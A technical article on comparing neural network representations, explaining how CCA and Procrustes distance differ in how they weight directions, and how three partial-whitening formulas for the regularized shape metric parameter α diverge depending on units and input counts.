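# Partial whitening in shape metrics: choosing between CCA and Procrustes distance when comparing neural representations

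## Two ways to compare representations, and how they weight directions

A layer of a neural network responds to each input with a pattern of activity across its units. The patterns it produces over a fixed set of inputs make up its representation of those inputs. Researchers compare representations to find out whether two networks process the same inputs in similar ways. The networks may be two image classifiers trained from different random initial weights, or a classifier and a region of mouse visual cortex. The comparison yields a single number for each pair, either a similarity or a distance.

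Many formulas exist for that number, and they often give conflicting results. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, pointed out that widely used measures conflict even on whether deep networks that differ only in random initialization learn similar representations. The choice of measure still changes conclusions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, re-examined the claim that networks converge on a shared representation as they get larger. After they corrected for chance similarity, the convergence largely disappeared under measures of global geometry, but measures of which inputs are near neighbours still showed agreement.

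Two of the older methods are canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Hotelling proposed in 1936, and orthogonal Procrustes analysis, which Schönemann worked out in 1966. DuPre and Poline (2019), in *An overview of functional alignment in artificial and biological neural networks*, found CCA more popular in deep learning and Procrustes more common in neuroscience, where it is called hyperalignment. The two methods are the same calculation on differently scaled data, although CCA searches for correlated combinations of units and Procrustes analysis rotates one cloud of points onto another.

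### Activation matrices and their directions

The activation matrix X of a network with n units contains its responses to m inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. A second network, shown the same inputs, has its own activation matrix Y. Each row of X and the same row of Y are responses to the same input, but a column of X has no particular relation to the same column of Y.

This rules out comparing the matrices by subtracting one from the other. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) show why in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*. Shuffling the columns of X only renumbers the units, but the entry-by-entry distance between X and the shuffled copy is almost always above zero. The matrices therefore have to be aligned first. If the networks differ in width, adding columns of zeros or reducing with principal components can give both matrices the same number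 of columns, n.

The usual first step is to centre each matrix by subtracting each column's mean. Every unit's average response over the inputs is then zero, so constant offsets don't affect the comparison. All matrices from here on are centred.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) then splits the matrix into three factors:

X = U S Vᵀ

Each column of U is a pattern of response over the inputs, with m numbers that give how strongly each input drives the pattern. The columns are orthogonal and have length 1. S is diagonal and holds the singular values s, one per pattern, in descending order. The matching column of V gives the mixture of units that carries the pattern. Below, a "direction" means a column of U, and its size is its singular value. The total squared response along a direction is s², and dividing this by the number of inputs gives the variance of the corresponding principal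 component. Summing s² over all directions gives ‖X‖², the sum of the squared entries of X.

These sizes are usually very unequal. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) notes that in many large recordings of neural populations, a small number of principal components captures a large fraction of the variability. Most of what follows is about how much weight to give the remaining directions.

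Multiplying X on the right by an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects the space of units, changes V in the SVD but leaves U and S unchanged. So any comparison that first removes rotations can depend only on the directions and their sizes.

### Procrustes alignment and the angle it leaves

The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection Q that brings Y as close as possible to X:

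minimize ‖X − YQ‖ over orthogonal Q

The distance that remains at the best Q is the Procrustes distance. It is named after the innkeeper of Greek legend who stretched his guests, or cut them down, to fit the bed, although a rotation does not stretch or shrink the representation.

Expanding ‖X − YQ‖² gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2⟨X, YQ⟩, where the inner product ⟨X, YQ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Q is orthogonal, so it doesn't change the norms, and the best Q is the one that maximizes the inner product, which equals the trace of XᵀYQ. The SVD of the small n × n matrix XᵀY is L D Mᵀ, with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on along the diagonal of D, so the trace equals that of DZ, where Z = MᵀQL. Z is also orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is at most the sum of the singular values. It reaches this maximum when Z is the identity, which means Q =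 MLᵀ.

The best attainable inner product is therefore the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, called the nuclear norm and written ‖XᵀY‖∗. Computing it requires no iterative search over rotations.

Dividing by the sizes of the two matrices turns the inner product into a cosine, and the arccosine of that is the angular distance:

θ = arccos( ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) )

An angle of 0° means that one representation is a rotated and possibly rescaled copy of the other, and 90° means that they share no directions. The same Q minimizes both the angle and the Procrustes distance. If we first scale both matrices to norm 1, as Ding and colleagues do before every comparison, the squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the two measures rank pairs of networks identically. The angle has the advantage that it doesn't change when all of a network's activations double.

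### CCA as Procrustes on whitened data

Textbooks usually present CCA as a sequence of searches. The first search finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly with each other. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. Each later search finds the next most correlated pair, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same network, until no more pairs can be formed. A correlation doesn't change when either variable is multiplied by a constant, so using correlations discards information about size.

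All the searches can run at once. Collect the weights in two matrices, W for X and W′ for Y, and the problem is to

maximize trace(WᵀXᵀYW′) subject to WᵀXᵀXW = I and W′ᵀYᵀYW′ = I

This already resembles the Procrustes problem, apart from the awkward constraints. Williams and colleagues remove the awkwardness by a change of variables. Define

Xʷ = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) and H = (XᵀX)^(1/2) W

and do the same for Y to get Yʷ and H′. The constraints now require only that H and H′ be orthogonal. Inside the trace they combine into a single orthogonal matrix Q = H′Hᵀ, which leaves

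maximize trace((Xʷ)ᵀYʷQ) over orthogonal Q

This is the Procrustes problem with Xʷ and Yʷ in place of X and Y. This step requires XᵀX and YᵀY to be invertible, so no unit can be an exact linear combination of the others, and there must be more inputs than units.

The SVD X = U S Vᵀ shows how Xʷ differs from X. The matrix (XᵀX)^(−1/2) equals V S⁻¹ Vᵀ, so Xʷ = U S Vᵀ V S⁻¹ Vᵀ = U Vᵀ. This transformation, called whitening, leaves the directions in U unchanged and sets every singular value to 1. (Whitening by the covariance matrix, which divides XᵀX by the number of inputs, differs only by a constant factor, which doesn't affect the angle.) *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) gives an example from a network's representations of the Digits data set. Before whitening, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6. Afterwards, they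 differed from 1 by about six millionths on average.

Whitening is not unique, because a whitened matrix stays white under any rotation. *A whitening approach to probabilistic canonical correlation analysis for omics data integration* (2018) describes CCA as the pair of whitenings in which the relation between the two data sets determines the rotations. The choice of rotation does not affect the distance, because the Procrustes step minimizes over all rotations.

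The canonical correlations are the singular values of (Xʷ)ᵀYʷ, and each lies between 0 and 1. Their sum is the nuclear norm of that matrix. A whitened matrix with n units has norm √n, so the cosine is the sum divided by n, and the CCA angle is the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation. Earlier studies of neural networks used the mean correlation itself as a similarity score.

Writing Y = U′ S′ V′ᵀ puts the two cosines side by side:

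Procrustes: ‖S UᵀU′ S′‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

CCA: ‖UᵀU′‖∗ / n

The matrix UᵀU′ contains the cosine between every direction of X and every direction of Y. The two methods differ only in how they weight these cosines. Procrustes multiplies each cosine by the sizes of its two directions, while CCA always uses a weight of 1. For two copies of the Digits network, the raw Procrustes calculation would give the largest direction about 2,400 times the weight of the smallest.

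*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) draws a similar contrast between CCA and centred kernel alignment (CKA), the index it recommends. The version of CCA that averages squared correlations adds up the squared overlaps with equal weights. Linear CKA multiplies each squared overlap by the variances of both directions, so it weights high-variance directions even more heavily than Procrustes does.

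### Three small networks

A toy example shows how much the two weightings can differ. Let u1 to u5 be five orthonormal patterns over the inputs, each with mean zero, and take three networks with three units each. The reference network R has singular values 10, 1 and 1 on u1, u2 and u3. For example, its first unit could respond with 10·u1, its second with u2 and its third with u3. Any rotation of these units would give the same distances.

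Network A has singular values 10, 1 and 1 on u1, u4 and u5, so it shares R's large direction but neither of its small ones. Network B has singular values 10, 1 and 1 on u4, u2 and u3, so it shares both of R's small directions, but R lacks its large direction.

R, A and B each have squared norm 100 + 1 + 1 = 102, and every overlap between directions is either 0 or 1. Under Procrustes, the shared direction u1 contributes 10 × 10 = 100 to the inner product of R and A, so their cosine is 100/102. For R and B, the shared directions u2 and u3 contribute 1 × 1 each, so their cosine is 2/102. Under CCA, a shared direction contributes 1 whatever its size. The canonical correlations are 1, 0, 0 for R with A (mean 1/3) and 1, 1, 0 for R with B (mean 2/3).

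| Pair | Shared directions | Procrustes cosine | Procrustes angle | CCA cosine | CCA angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and A | u1 | 100/102 | 11.4° | 1/3 | 70.5° |
| R and B | u2, u3 | 2/102 | 88.9° | 2/3 | 48.2° |
| A and B | u4 | 10/102 | 84.4° | 1/3 | 70.5° |

Which network is closer to R depends on the metric. By Procrustes, A is almost identical to R and B is almost unrelated to it, but by CCA, B is closer to R by more than 20°. When A and B are compared with each other, the sizes of u4 are multiplied. It has size 1 in A and size 10 in B, so it contributes 1 × 10 = 10.

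Both sets of numbers are correct, but each leaves something out. The angle between R and A is only 11.4°, even though two of their three directions are completely different. The 48.2° between R and B depends on two perfect correlations along directions that hold about 2% of either network's squared response. Wu and Pillow warn that responses can be highly correlated along a CCA axis that explains very little of the variability. A small change to the example illustrates the objection that Kornblith and colleagues raised. If B shared only u2 with R, and not u3, CCA would place A and B at the same 70.5° from R, even though A matches R's largest direction and B matches a tiny one.

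The effect also appears in real networks, though less clearly. Ding and colleagues took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components starting from the smallest. They counted the change as detectable once the truncated representation was further from the original than that of a network trained from a different random seed was. A variant of CCA that gives some extra weight to high-variance directions detected the change after about 55% of the components were deleted, Procrustes after about 85%, and CKA after 97%. This is the order expected from how the measures weight directions. The percentages don't isolate the effect of weighting, though, because the thresholds also depend on how much each measure varies between seeds.

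### What α is for

The regularized shape metrics of Williams and colleagues allow options between multiplying by the full sizes and discarding them. A parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how far whitening goes before the Procrustes step. With partial whitening, a large direction still outweighs a small one, but by less than in the raw activations. In the example, B is nearer to R at one end of the range and A is nearer at the other, so the order flips somewhere in between. The flip point depends on the formula that connects the two ends. Which side of it to use depends on whether small directions should count for the question at hand.

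Full whitening (α = 0) gives the CCA angle, and no whitening (α = 1) gives the Procrustes angle. Williams and colleagues also call α = 1 "fully regularized," which can be confusing. In their usage, more regularization means less whitening and a distance closer to Procrustes.

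## Three formulas that share the same ends

Three formulas interpolate between CCA (α = 0) and Procrustes distance (α = 1), so a statement such as "we set α = 0.5" does not identify a metric. Williams and colleagues give two of the formulas, one in the main text of their paper and one in its supplement. The third appears as a comment in netrep, the Python library that Williams (2022) published for computing these distances. All three agree at α = 0 and α = 1, but in between they can differ on which of two networks is closer to a third.

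### From matrices to singular values

Each formula multiplies X on the right by an n × n matrix built from XᵀX, and the Procrustes step then runs as before. Because XᵀX equals V S² Vᵀ, this multiplication, like full whitening, leaves the directions in U unchanged and only changes each direction's size from s to f(s). We can therefore compare two formulas by comparing their f.

The formula in the main text takes a weighted average of two multipliers. One is the identity, which does nothing, and the other is the whitening matrix:

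X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2))

Whitening multiplies a direction of size s by 1/s, so the average multiplies it by α + (1 − α)/s. The new size is

f(s) = αs + (1 − α)

This is the mixed formula.

The supplement starts from the optimization problem instead. It blends the CCA constraint, WᵀXᵀXW = I, with the Procrustes one, WᵀW = I:

Wᵀ((1 − α)XᵀX + αI)W = I

The change of variables that turned CCA into a Procrustes problem works here too. Setting H = ((1 − α)XᵀX + αI)^(1/2) W makes H orthogonal, and what remains is the Procrustes problem on

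X((1 − α)XᵀX + αI)^(−1/2)

The matrix inside the brackets has eigenvalues (1 − α)s² + α, so a direction of size s ends up with size

f(s) = s / √((1 − α)s² + α)

The ridge formula takes its name from the statistical term for a constant added to the diagonal of a covariance matrix. Scaling all directions by the same factor doesn't change the angle, so the constraint is equivalent to adding k = α/(1 − α) to every eigenvalue of XᵀX and whitening with the result. For example, k is 1 at α = 0.5 and 9 at α = 0.9.

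The third route goes through the exponents. Whitening multiplies X by XᵀX raised to the power −1/2, and leaving X alone amounts to using the power 0. The exponents in between give

X(XᵀX)^(−(1 − α)/2)

which multiplies a direction of size s by s^(−(1 − α)) and leaves it with size

f(s) = s^α

This is the power formula.

Setting α = 0 gives f(s) = 1 in all three formulas, and α = 1 gives f(s) = s. For α between 0 and 1, each formula is a weighted mean of the whitened size, 1, and the raw size, s, with weight α on s. The mixed formula is the arithmetic mean and the power formula is the geometric mean. The ridge formula averages the inverse squares of 1 and s, then takes the inverse square root, which pulls the result towards the smaller of the two. By the standard inequality between means, the mixed formula gives the largest value and the ridge formula the smallest, for every s other than 1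 and every α strictly between 0 and 1.

At α = 0.5, three directions of very different sizes come out as follows.

| Singular value s | Mixed | Power | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.1 | 0.014 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because the angle divides by the norms. In the raw data, the first direction is 10 times the size of the second, and the second is 100 times the size of the third. The mixed formula reduces the first ratio to 5.5 and the second to about 2. Ridge reduces them to 1.41 and about 71. The power formula reduces them to their square roots, 3.16 and 10.

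This pattern follows from the formulas. In the mixed formula, the term αs dominates when s is well above (1 − α)/α, so large directions keep their raw proportions, as they do under Procrustes. When s is well below that point, the constant 1 − α dominates, and small directions come out the same size, as they do under CCA. Ridge does the reverse. When s² is well above α/(1 − α), f(s) levels off at 1/√(1 − α), so large directions come out the same size. When s² is well below α/(1 − α), f(s) is close to s/√α, so small directions keep their raw proportions and stay small. The power formula has no such turning point, because it turns every ratio r into r^α, whatever the size of the directions being compared.

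So a "partly whitened" representation could be one whose small directions have been equalized or one whose large directions have been, which are nearly opposite treatments. The formulas agree closely when all the sizes are near 1. For example, at α = 0.5, a direction of size 1.2 becomes 1.10 under mixed, 1.095 under power and 1.09 under ridge. The choice matters when sizes vary widely, as they usually do in neural data.

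The three α's also can't be converted into one another. Setting α = 0.045 in the mixed formula reproduces the ridge ratio of 1.41 between directions of size 10 and 1, but the direction of size 0.01 then comes out at 0.96, where ridge gave it 0.014. A matching α always exists when there are only two distinct sizes, but generally not when there are three.

### What happens to very small directions

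The mixed formula gives every direction with a nonzero singular value a size of at least 1 − α, however small it was originally. This hardly matters for a single direction, but a layer with hundreds of units may have a few large directions and many tiny ones, and the effects of inflating the tiny ones add up.

If the reference network R from the earlier example, with singular values 10, 1 and 1, gains 97 units that add 97 directions with singular value 0.01, the new directions together hold about 0.01% of the total squared response. Partial whitening at α = 0.5 raises their share to 43% under the mixed formula, 7.5% under the power formula and 0.5% under the ridge formula.

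We can compare this network with a second one that has the same three main directions but 97 different tiny ones, orthogonal to the first network's tiny directions. The tiny directions might be measurement noise or real responses that the networks don't share.

| Method | Angle between the two networks |
|---|---|
| CCA (α = 0) | 88.3° |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 55.5° |
| Power, α = 0.5 | 22.3° |
| Ridge, α = 0.5 | 5.6° |
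| Procrustes (α = 1) | 0.8° |

The three middle rows use the same α on the same data, yet their angles range from one that makes the networks look nearly identical to one more than halfway to unrelated. The ridge angle is the sensible one of the three if the tail is noise, but if the tail is a real difference between the networks, ridge nearly hides it, and Procrustes would hide it even more.

It would be easy to conclude from this table that ridge is simply the more Procrustes-like formula, so that one could correct for the difference by using a smaller α. That is only true of the small directions. Among directions with s² well above α/(1 − α), ridge is closer to CCA than the other two are. (What counts as large or small here depends on the units of the activations.)

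### Does α cure an ill-conditioned covariance?

Williams and colleagues give a numerical reason for setting α above 0. They write that the covariance matrix of a real representation is often ill-conditioned or singular, so some regularization is typically necessary. A singular matrix has an eigenvalue of zero and therefore no inverse. An ill-conditioned matrix has an inverse, but some of its eigenvalues are so small relative to the others that inverting it greatly magnifies small errors. If s is a millionth, full whitening multiplies any rounding error or noise along that direction by a million.

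Any fix must limit the multiplier. Ridge's multiplier, 1/√((1 − α)s² + α), never exceeds 1/√α, which is 1.41 at α = 0.5 and only 10 at α = 0.01. Ridge also works when a singular value is exactly zero, because the matrix to be inverted has no eigenvalue below α.

The mixed formula's multiplier, α + (1 − α)/s, has no such limit. At α = 0.5, a singular value of one millionth gives a multiplier of about 500,000, half of what full whitening would apply. At s = 0 the multiplier is undefined, because the formula still contains the inverse square root of XᵀX. The remark therefore holds for the formula in the supplement but not for the equation it accompanies in the main text. Raising α restores the size of large directions, so the magnified ones make up a smaller share of the total, but no α below 1 makes the inverse root safe to compute.

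Under the mixed formula, a negligible change in the data can also noticeably change the distance. Suppose one unit of a network is an exact copy of another. The activation matrix then has a singular value of zero, with no corresponding response pattern. If rounding error makes the copy imperfect by one part in a trillion, a direction appears whose pattern consists entirely of rounding error, and the mixed formula gives it a size of about 1 − α. Under ridge, and under the power formula for any α above 0, the size of such a direction falls to zero along with its singular value. The power formula's multiplier still grows without limit as s shrinks, but more slowly than under full whitening. At α = 0.5, it is 1,000 for a singular value of a millionth.

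Code that uses the mixed formula therefore needs an added safeguard. In netrep, Williams's whitening function computes the eigenvalues of XᵀX and replaces any below 10⁻⁷ with 10⁻⁷ before applying the formula. This floor corresponds to a singular value of about 0.0003. Below that, the multiplier stops growing, so the new size shrinks to zero in proportion to s. At α = 0.5, a singular value of 10⁻⁶ becomes about 0.0016, while the formula without the floor would give 0.5.

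The function in the code therefore differs slightly from the one in the paper. It follows the mixed formula above the floor and behaves more like ridge below it. The floor applies at any α, including 0. According to the library's documentation, matrices padded with columns of zeros require some regularization, but with the floor in place the calculation runs without it. Dropping the directions with the least variance before whitening would also avoid the problem.

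Padding with zeros is a common source of zero eigenvalues. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, measured distances between image-classifier layers of different widths. They gave every layer 100 columns by reducing wide layers to their top principal components and padding narrow ones with zeros, then applied the mixed formula at α = 0. They also treated the correct labels as a representation, with one column for each of ten classes. Padding that matrix to 100 columns takes 90 columns of zeros, each of which adds a zero eigenvalue to the covariance. The formula as written is undefined for those eigenvalues, so any program that implements it must skip them or raise them to a positive minimum.

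### Where A and B change places

In the three-network example, each formula puts the point where A overtakes B as R's nearer neighbour at a different α.

After partial whitening, each of the three networks has squared norm f(10)² + 2f(1)². The shared large direction contributes f(10)² to the inner product of R and A, and the two shared small ones contribute 2f(1)² to that of R and B. The two pairs are tied when

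f(10)² = 2f(1)²

Since f(1) = 1 under every formula, the tie occurs where f(10) = √2, or about 1.414. Under the mixed formula, f(10) = 1 + 9α, which gives α = 0.046. Under the power formula, 10^α = √2 gives α = 0.15. Under the ridge formula, 100/(100 − 99α) = 2 gives α = 50/99, or 0.505. Both angles are 60° at the tie under all three formulas.

| Formula | α at the tie | R to A at α = 0.5 | R to B at α = 0.5 |
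|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.046 | 20.3° | 86.4° |
| Power | 0.15 | 33.6° | 80.4° |
| Ridge | 0.505 | 60.2° | 59.8° |

At α = 0.3, A is closer to R than B is under the mixed formula (29° versus 83°), but B is closer under ridge (54° versus 65°). Two research groups could therefore analyse these networks without error and publish opposite findings. If both papers gave only the value of α, readers could not tell why they disagreed.

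The gap between the formulas widens as the large direction grows. If its singular value were 100 instead of 10, the tie would move to α = 0.004 under the mixed formula and to 0.075 under power. Under ridge it would hardly move, from 0.505 to 0.50005, because the ratio of any direction's squared size to that of a direction of size 1 can't exceed 1/(1 − α). For one large direction to balance two small ones, that ratio has to reach 2, which is impossible below α = 0.5, however large the direction is.

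Sweeping α in even steps of 0.1 will therefore give different results depending on the formula. With the mixed formula, the CCA-like part of the range ends at α = 0.046, so this example is already past its tie at the first step. With ridge, B stays nearer for the first half of the sweep, and the large direction regains most of its weight only close to the end. At α = 0.9, it is still only 3 times the size of a small one under ridge, a ratio the mixed formula reaches at α = 0.23 and the power formula at α = 0.48. The power formula is the only one of the three for which equal steps in α always multiply the ratio by the same factor.

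### Where the formulas came from

Ridge is the oldest of the three. The economist Hrishikesh Vinod introduced the "canonical ridge" in 1976, in an article on the econometrics of joint production. The method adds a constant k, which can be any positive number, to the diagonal of each data set's covariance matrix before running CCA. Substituting k = α/(1 − α) replaces k with a parameter α that lies between 0 and 1.

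Arthur Tenenhaus and Michel Tenenhaus built the same idea into regularized generalized CCA in 2011, for any number of data sets. Each data set gets a parameter τ between 0 and 1, and its weights must be scaled so that τ times their squared length plus (1 − τ) times the variance of the weighted sum they produce equals 1. For a single column of W, this is the ridge constraint above, with τ in place of α and the variance in place of the sum of squares.

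Neuroscientists reached the ridge formula from the Procrustes end. Hyperalignment rotates the brain scans of different people into a common space, so that activity in one brain can be matched with activity in another. *Regularized hyperalignment of multi-set fMRI data* (Xu, Lorbert and colleagues, 2012) related hyperalignment to CCA through the SVD, then used regularization to move between them. This improved the classification of one person's scans using other people's scans.

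*Kernel Hyperalignment*, a companion work by Lorbert and Ramadge from the same year, gives the formula explicitly. It constrains the alignment of each person's data with a matrix αI + βΦᵀΦ, where Φ holds features computed from the scans. When the features are the recorded activity itself and β = 1 − α, this is the same constraint that appeared nine years later in the supplement of the 2021 paper. Their α also runs in the same direction, with hyperalignment at α = 1. They require α to be above zero, which guarantees that the matrix has an inverse square root, so their version can approach CCA but not reach it. Lorbert and Ramadge aligned every person to a group average to get data for training a classifier, whereas Williams and colleagues wanted a distance between each pair of networks.

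The 2021 paper presents both the mixed formula and the ridge formula without distinguishing them. The main text gives the mixed formula, then says that for α > 0 the resulting values can be viewed as ridge-regularized canonical correlations. It cites Vinod and refers readers to the supplement, which derives the ridge formula using the same symbol α. The values are regularized canonical correlations in a loose sense, but a reader who takes that sentence literally and implements the supplement's formula will get different distances from one who implements the main text's.

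The netrep library contains all three formulas. Its active code uses the mixed formula, and Williams gives the power formula in a comment below it as an alternative regularization strategy. The ridge formula is a special case of one in a disabled module for kernel methods, which compare networks through the similarities between inputs instead of through the units. When a second regularization parameter is zero, that module replaces each eigenvalue w of the similarity matrix with w/√((1 − α)w² + αw). If the similarities are ordinary inner products, w equals s², and the expression simplifies to the ridge formula.

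The power formula is closely related to Hà Quang Minh's alpha-Procrustes metrics (2019), which were developed without neural networks in mind. These metrics measure the distance between two positive definite matrices P and R by raising both to a power a, rotating one to bring it as close as possible to the other, and dividing the remaining distance by a. To apply this to networks, let P be XXᵀ, the m × m matrix of inner products between responses to different inputs, and let R be YYᵀ. The eigenvectors of P are the directions in U and its eigenvalues are s². Raising P to the power a turns each eigenvalue into s^(2a), the size that the power formula assigns when α = 2a. Minh's distance at exponent a is therefore the Procrustes distance after partial whitening at α = 2a, divided by a. At a = 1/2 it is twice the ordinary Procrustes distance between X and Y.

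As a approaches zero, however, Minh's metric becomes the log-Euclidean distance, the distance between the logarithms of the two matrices, whereas the power formula becomes CCA. The limits differ because Minh's metric divides by a. Any positive definite matrix raised to the power zero is the identity, so without the division all distances would shrink to zero. CCA avoids this only because a network usually has fewer units than there are inputs. XXᵀ then has eigenvalues of exactly zero, which stay at zero for every positive power, so the limit keeps only the set of directions the network uses. But such a matrix isn't positive definite, so its logarithm doesn't exist and Minh's limit needs a regularizing term. The results on alpha-Procrustes metrics therefore apply to the power formula for α above 0, but they don't give a reason to prefer it near the CCA end.

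It is unclear how much of the published work depends on the choice of formula. Lange and colleagues report shape metrics only at α = 0, and most of the results in the 2021 paper are at α = 1. The formulas coincide at both values. The exception is an experiment on how many inputs are needed to estimate a distance, which includes a curve at α = 0.5. That curve presumably used the mixed formula, since the main text defines the metric that way and netrep uses the same formula.

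## Fixing the units so that α has a meaning

Even with the formula specified, α = 0.5 can mean strong whitening or almost none. In both the mixed formula, αs + (1 − α), and the ridge formula, s / √((1 − α)s² + α), the treatment of a direction depends on whether s is large or small compared with a fixed number, which is 1 when α = 0.5. But s is measured in the same units as the activations, so switching to a unit a thousand times smaller makes every s a thousand times larger.

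Suppose we multiply the whole matrix X by a constant c. The mixed formula now gives αcs + (1 − α), which weights s against the constant c times as heavily as before. The ridge formula gives s / √((1 − α)s² + α/c²), so its α term shrinks by c². In terms of the odds α/(1 − α), multiplying X by c has the same effect on the angle as

- multiplying the odds by c in the mixed formula
- dividing the odds by c² in the ridge formula

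As the activations grow, the mixed formula therefore drifts towards Procrustes and the ridge formula towards CCA. The power formula gives c^α s^α. The factor c^α is the same for every direction, so it cancels when we divide by the norms to compute the angle, and the power formula doesn't drift.

R, A and B from the running example all have norm √102, or about 10.1. Dividing each matrix by its norm turns the singular values 10, 1 and 1 into 0.990, 0.099 and 0.099. The directions and the ratios between the singular values stay the same, but two of the three formulas now give very different results.

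| Formula | α at the tie, raw | α at the tie, unit norm | R to A at α = 0.5, raw | R to A at α = 0.5, unit norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.046 | 0.33 | 20.3° | 51.6° |
| Power | 0.15 | 0.15 | 33.6° | 33.6° |
| Ridge | 0.505 | 0.01 | 60.2° | 15.8° |

On the raw matrices at α = 0.5, the mixed formula came closer than ridge to the Procrustes distance between R and A, 11.4°. On the normalized matrices, ridge is closer. So even whether ridge whitens large directions more strongly than the mixed formula depends on the units.

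### Units and the number of inputs

In neuroscience the unit is often arbitrary. Williams and colleagues summarized recordings from 48 mouse brain regions as spike counts per movie frame, with each frame lasting about a thirtieth of a second. They could have used spikes per second instead, which would have made every entry about 30 times larger. Under the mixed formula, α = 0.5 on the rates whitens as much as α = 0.97 on the counts. Under ridge, α = 0.5 on the rates matches α = 0.001 on the counts. Their analysis of these recordings used α = 1, where the unit makes no difference.

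The scale of activations in an artificial network is also arbitrary. If we multiply a layer's activations by 10 and divide the next layer's incoming weights by 10, the network's outputs stay the same.

The number of inputs matters too, because s² is a sum over inputs. Doubling the number of inputs from the same source roughly doubles every s², so s grows with √m. Dividing XᵀX by m would remove this growth. Williams and colleagues don't do this in their main-text equation, but Lange and colleagues do in their version of the same mixed formula. With the 1,000 images Lange and colleagues used, α = 0.5 in their version corresponds to α = 0.03 in the original. They only ran it at α = 0, where the two versions agree.

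The Digits network from *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* shows how much the division can matter. Its largest direction is about 49 times the size of its smallest. If its covariance eigenvalues are variances per input, the mixed formula at α = 0.5 reduces this ratio to 6.3 and ridge reduces it to 8.1. Without the division, 1,000 inputs would make every s about 32 times larger. The mixed formula would then give a ratio of 39, close to no whitening, and ridge would give 1.03, close to full whitening. The power formula gives 7.0 with or without the division.

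In the 2021 supplement, Williams and colleagues point out that the inner product over m inputs differs from an average over inputs only by the factor 1/m, and conclude that their distances estimate a distance over the whole population of possible inputs. This conclusion holds at α = 0 and α = 1. In between, without dividing by m, the mixed formula converges to Procrustes for every α above 0 as the number of inputs grows, and ridge converges to CCA for every α below 1, so α = 0.5 doesn't define an intermediate population distance.

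If they used the equation as printed in their experiment on sample size, a hundredfold increase in m would have moved the whitening on the α = 0.5 curve to the equivalent of α = 0.91. Some of the change along that curve could then come from weaker whitening, and the rest from estimation error.

The same problem can arise between layers of one network. In their image classifiers, each position in a layer's output counts as a separate input, so m runs from 100,000 in the last layer they analysed to about 102 million in the first. That alone makes s 32 times larger in the first layer. They used α = 1 there as well, but repeating the analysis at α = 0.5 would whiten early and late layers to quite different degrees.

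### A network at a distance from itself

The angular distance depends on overall scale when whitening is partial. Lange and colleagues list it as scale-invariant, meaning that X and any nonzero multiple of X are at distance zero, because it divides by the norms of both matrices. The division comes after partial whitening, and by then the scale has already changed the relative sizes of the directions.

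If a network has singular values 10 and 1, a copy with activations 10 times larger has singular values 100 and 10. At α = 0.5, the mixed formula changes the original's values to 5.5 and 1, and the copy's to 50.5 and 5.5. Both networks have the same directions, so the distance between them is the angle between the vectors (5.5, 1) and (50.5, 5.5), which is 4.1°. Ridge gives 1.407 and 1 for the original and 1.414 and 1.407 for the copy, so the angle is 9.5°. Under the power formula, the angle is zero.

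The error can get much larger. If one copy of R is scaled down far enough and the other up far enough, one ends up almost fully whitened and the other almost raw, and the angle between them approaches 46.7°. This happens under either formula, at any α strictly between 0 and 1. That angle is more than twice the 20.3° that the mixed formula gives between the raw matrices R and A at α = 0.5, even though R and A differ in two of their three directions.

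The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) correctly notes in its table of invariances that whether the partial whitening metric ignores scale depends on the hyperparameters. With the mixed and ridge formulas, the metric ignores scale only at the two ends of the α range, unless the matrices are normalized first.

### Does netrep already take care of this?

In the netrep library by Williams, the `whiten` function in `utils.py` has an option called `preserve_variance`, and the class that computes the distances always switches it on. With the option on, the function multiplies the partly whitened matrix by a single number that restores the original total variance.

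The function applies this rescaling after the mixed formula, which is too late to fix the units. It scales every direction by the same number, so their proportions don't change, and the angular distance then divides that number out. The angles are therefore identical with the option on or off. The function also doesn't divide XᵀX by m, so the points above about units and input counts apply to netrep.

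The option does affect netrep's Euclidean distance, making it more sensitive to scale. At α = 0, whitening alone would remove the scale, so the distance between R and 10R would be zero. Restoring the variance also restores the scale, and the distance becomes 90.9. Lange and colleagues describe the Euclidean version as scale-invariant at α = 0, which is true of their formula but not of this code.

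A user can fix the angular distance by centring each matrix and dividing it by its norm before passing it to netrep. The eigenvalues then sum to 1, so netrep's floor on them always applies to directions that hold less than a ten-millionth of the total squared response.

### Which normalization?

Dividing by the norm gives every network a total variance of 1, where variance is the sum of squares. This is already common in plain Procrustes comparisons. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) centres each representation and rescales it to unit norm before measuring the angle. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) normalizes before finding the best rotation, then fits a scale factor separately and reports it, so that readers can tell a change in overall size from a change in shape. Reporting the scale factor is a good practice because normalizing discards the overall size.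 The normalization has no effect on the angle at α = 1, but with partial whitening it determines what α means.

One obvious alternative is to scale each matrix so that the mean of s² over its n directions is 1, which is the same as multiplying the unit-norm matrix by √n. The other is to divide X by √m, which removes the dependence on the number of inputs but keeps the activation units.

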